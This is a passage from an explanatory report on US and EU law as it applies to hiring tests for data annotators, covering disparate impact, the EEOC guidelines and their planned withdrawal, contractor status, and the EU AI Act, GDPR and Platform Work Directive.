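A test can break US law even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this principle, known as disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into law, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. It is now part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. If an applicant shows that a particular test causes a disparity, the employer must prove that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

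The Uniform Guidelines describe how an employer can show that a selection method is valid, and several of their provisions apply to annotation tests. When two methods are about equally valid, the EEOC expects the employer to use the one with less adverse impact. Evidence that supports using a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking applicants and taking the highest scorers.

The guidelines also advise employers not to select on skills that people normally learn in a brief orientation, if doing so has an adverse impact. Firms therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason not to test untrained applicants on a developer's private rules. A trainability test seems safer because everyone gets the lesson first, but the firm would still need evidence that people who learn quickly in the lesson go on to produce good labels.

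In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), that directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Its stated purpose, quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".

In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose, while a challenger must show that the test directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

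By contrast, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law makes employers check whether a screen measures what the job requires. Burrows considers this check more important when software rejects people for reasons the employer can't explain.

The Justice Department's opinion did not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. The agency later sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw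 Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Withdrawing the guidelines would change the law little. The EEOC's regulatory plan (2026) explains that Title VII lets the agency issue binding rules only on procedures, records and reporting, so the guidelines were always its interpretation of the statute. But employers would lose the accepted method for defending a test. National Law Review advises them to keep their validation records, because courts may continue to judge tests by the same principles. Some states and cities are also adding requirements, including bias audits of automated hiring tools. A data firm that has checked whether its trial task predicts label quality will be in a better position whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn.

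### Contractors

Many annotators may not have these protections. Title VII covers employees and people applying to be employees, but generally not independent contractors, which is how data firms usually classify annotators. Courts look beyond the contract's label to the actual relationship, including how much control the firm has over the work, so monitoring software and detailed instructions like those on Katya's projects could support an annotator's claim to be an employee.

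Contractors have some protection against racial discrimination. A federal law from 1866, now known as Section 1981, covers contracts of all kinds, but a person who sues under it must prove that the discrimination was intentional, and an unequal pass rate is not enough by itself. For a firm that hires only genuine contractors in the United States, the four-fifths rule may therefore be more useful as a check on its own test than as a legal standard.

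### European rules on AI in recruitment

European Union law depends less on whether annotators are employees or contractors. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The category also covers access to self-employment, so a system may still be high-risk if the firm hires its annotators as contractors. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and check the quality of their data. Companies that use them must arrange human oversight and tell applicants about the system.

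An AI interviewer that scores applicants would normally fall into this category. A trial task that a computer marks against a fixed answer key probably would not, because counting correct answers doesn't involve AI as the Act defines it. Most of these duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a firm recruiting in Europe needs to check which date applies. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. That is a good reason not to let an AI interviewer judge whether an applicant sounds enthusiastic.

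Even a simple automatic pass mark can raise a problem under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Article 22 restricts important decisions made about people without human involvement. Exceptions exist, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but the firm must then usually let them ask for a human review and contest the decision. These reviews could also help the firm, since an applicant who challenges a "wrong" answer may have found a mistake in the answer key or a question about values that should never have been scored.

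The EU's Platform Work Directive could also change annotators' status. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. When the facts indicate that a digital labor platform controls and directs someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work, but whether a particular data firm counts as a platform depends on how it organizes the work.
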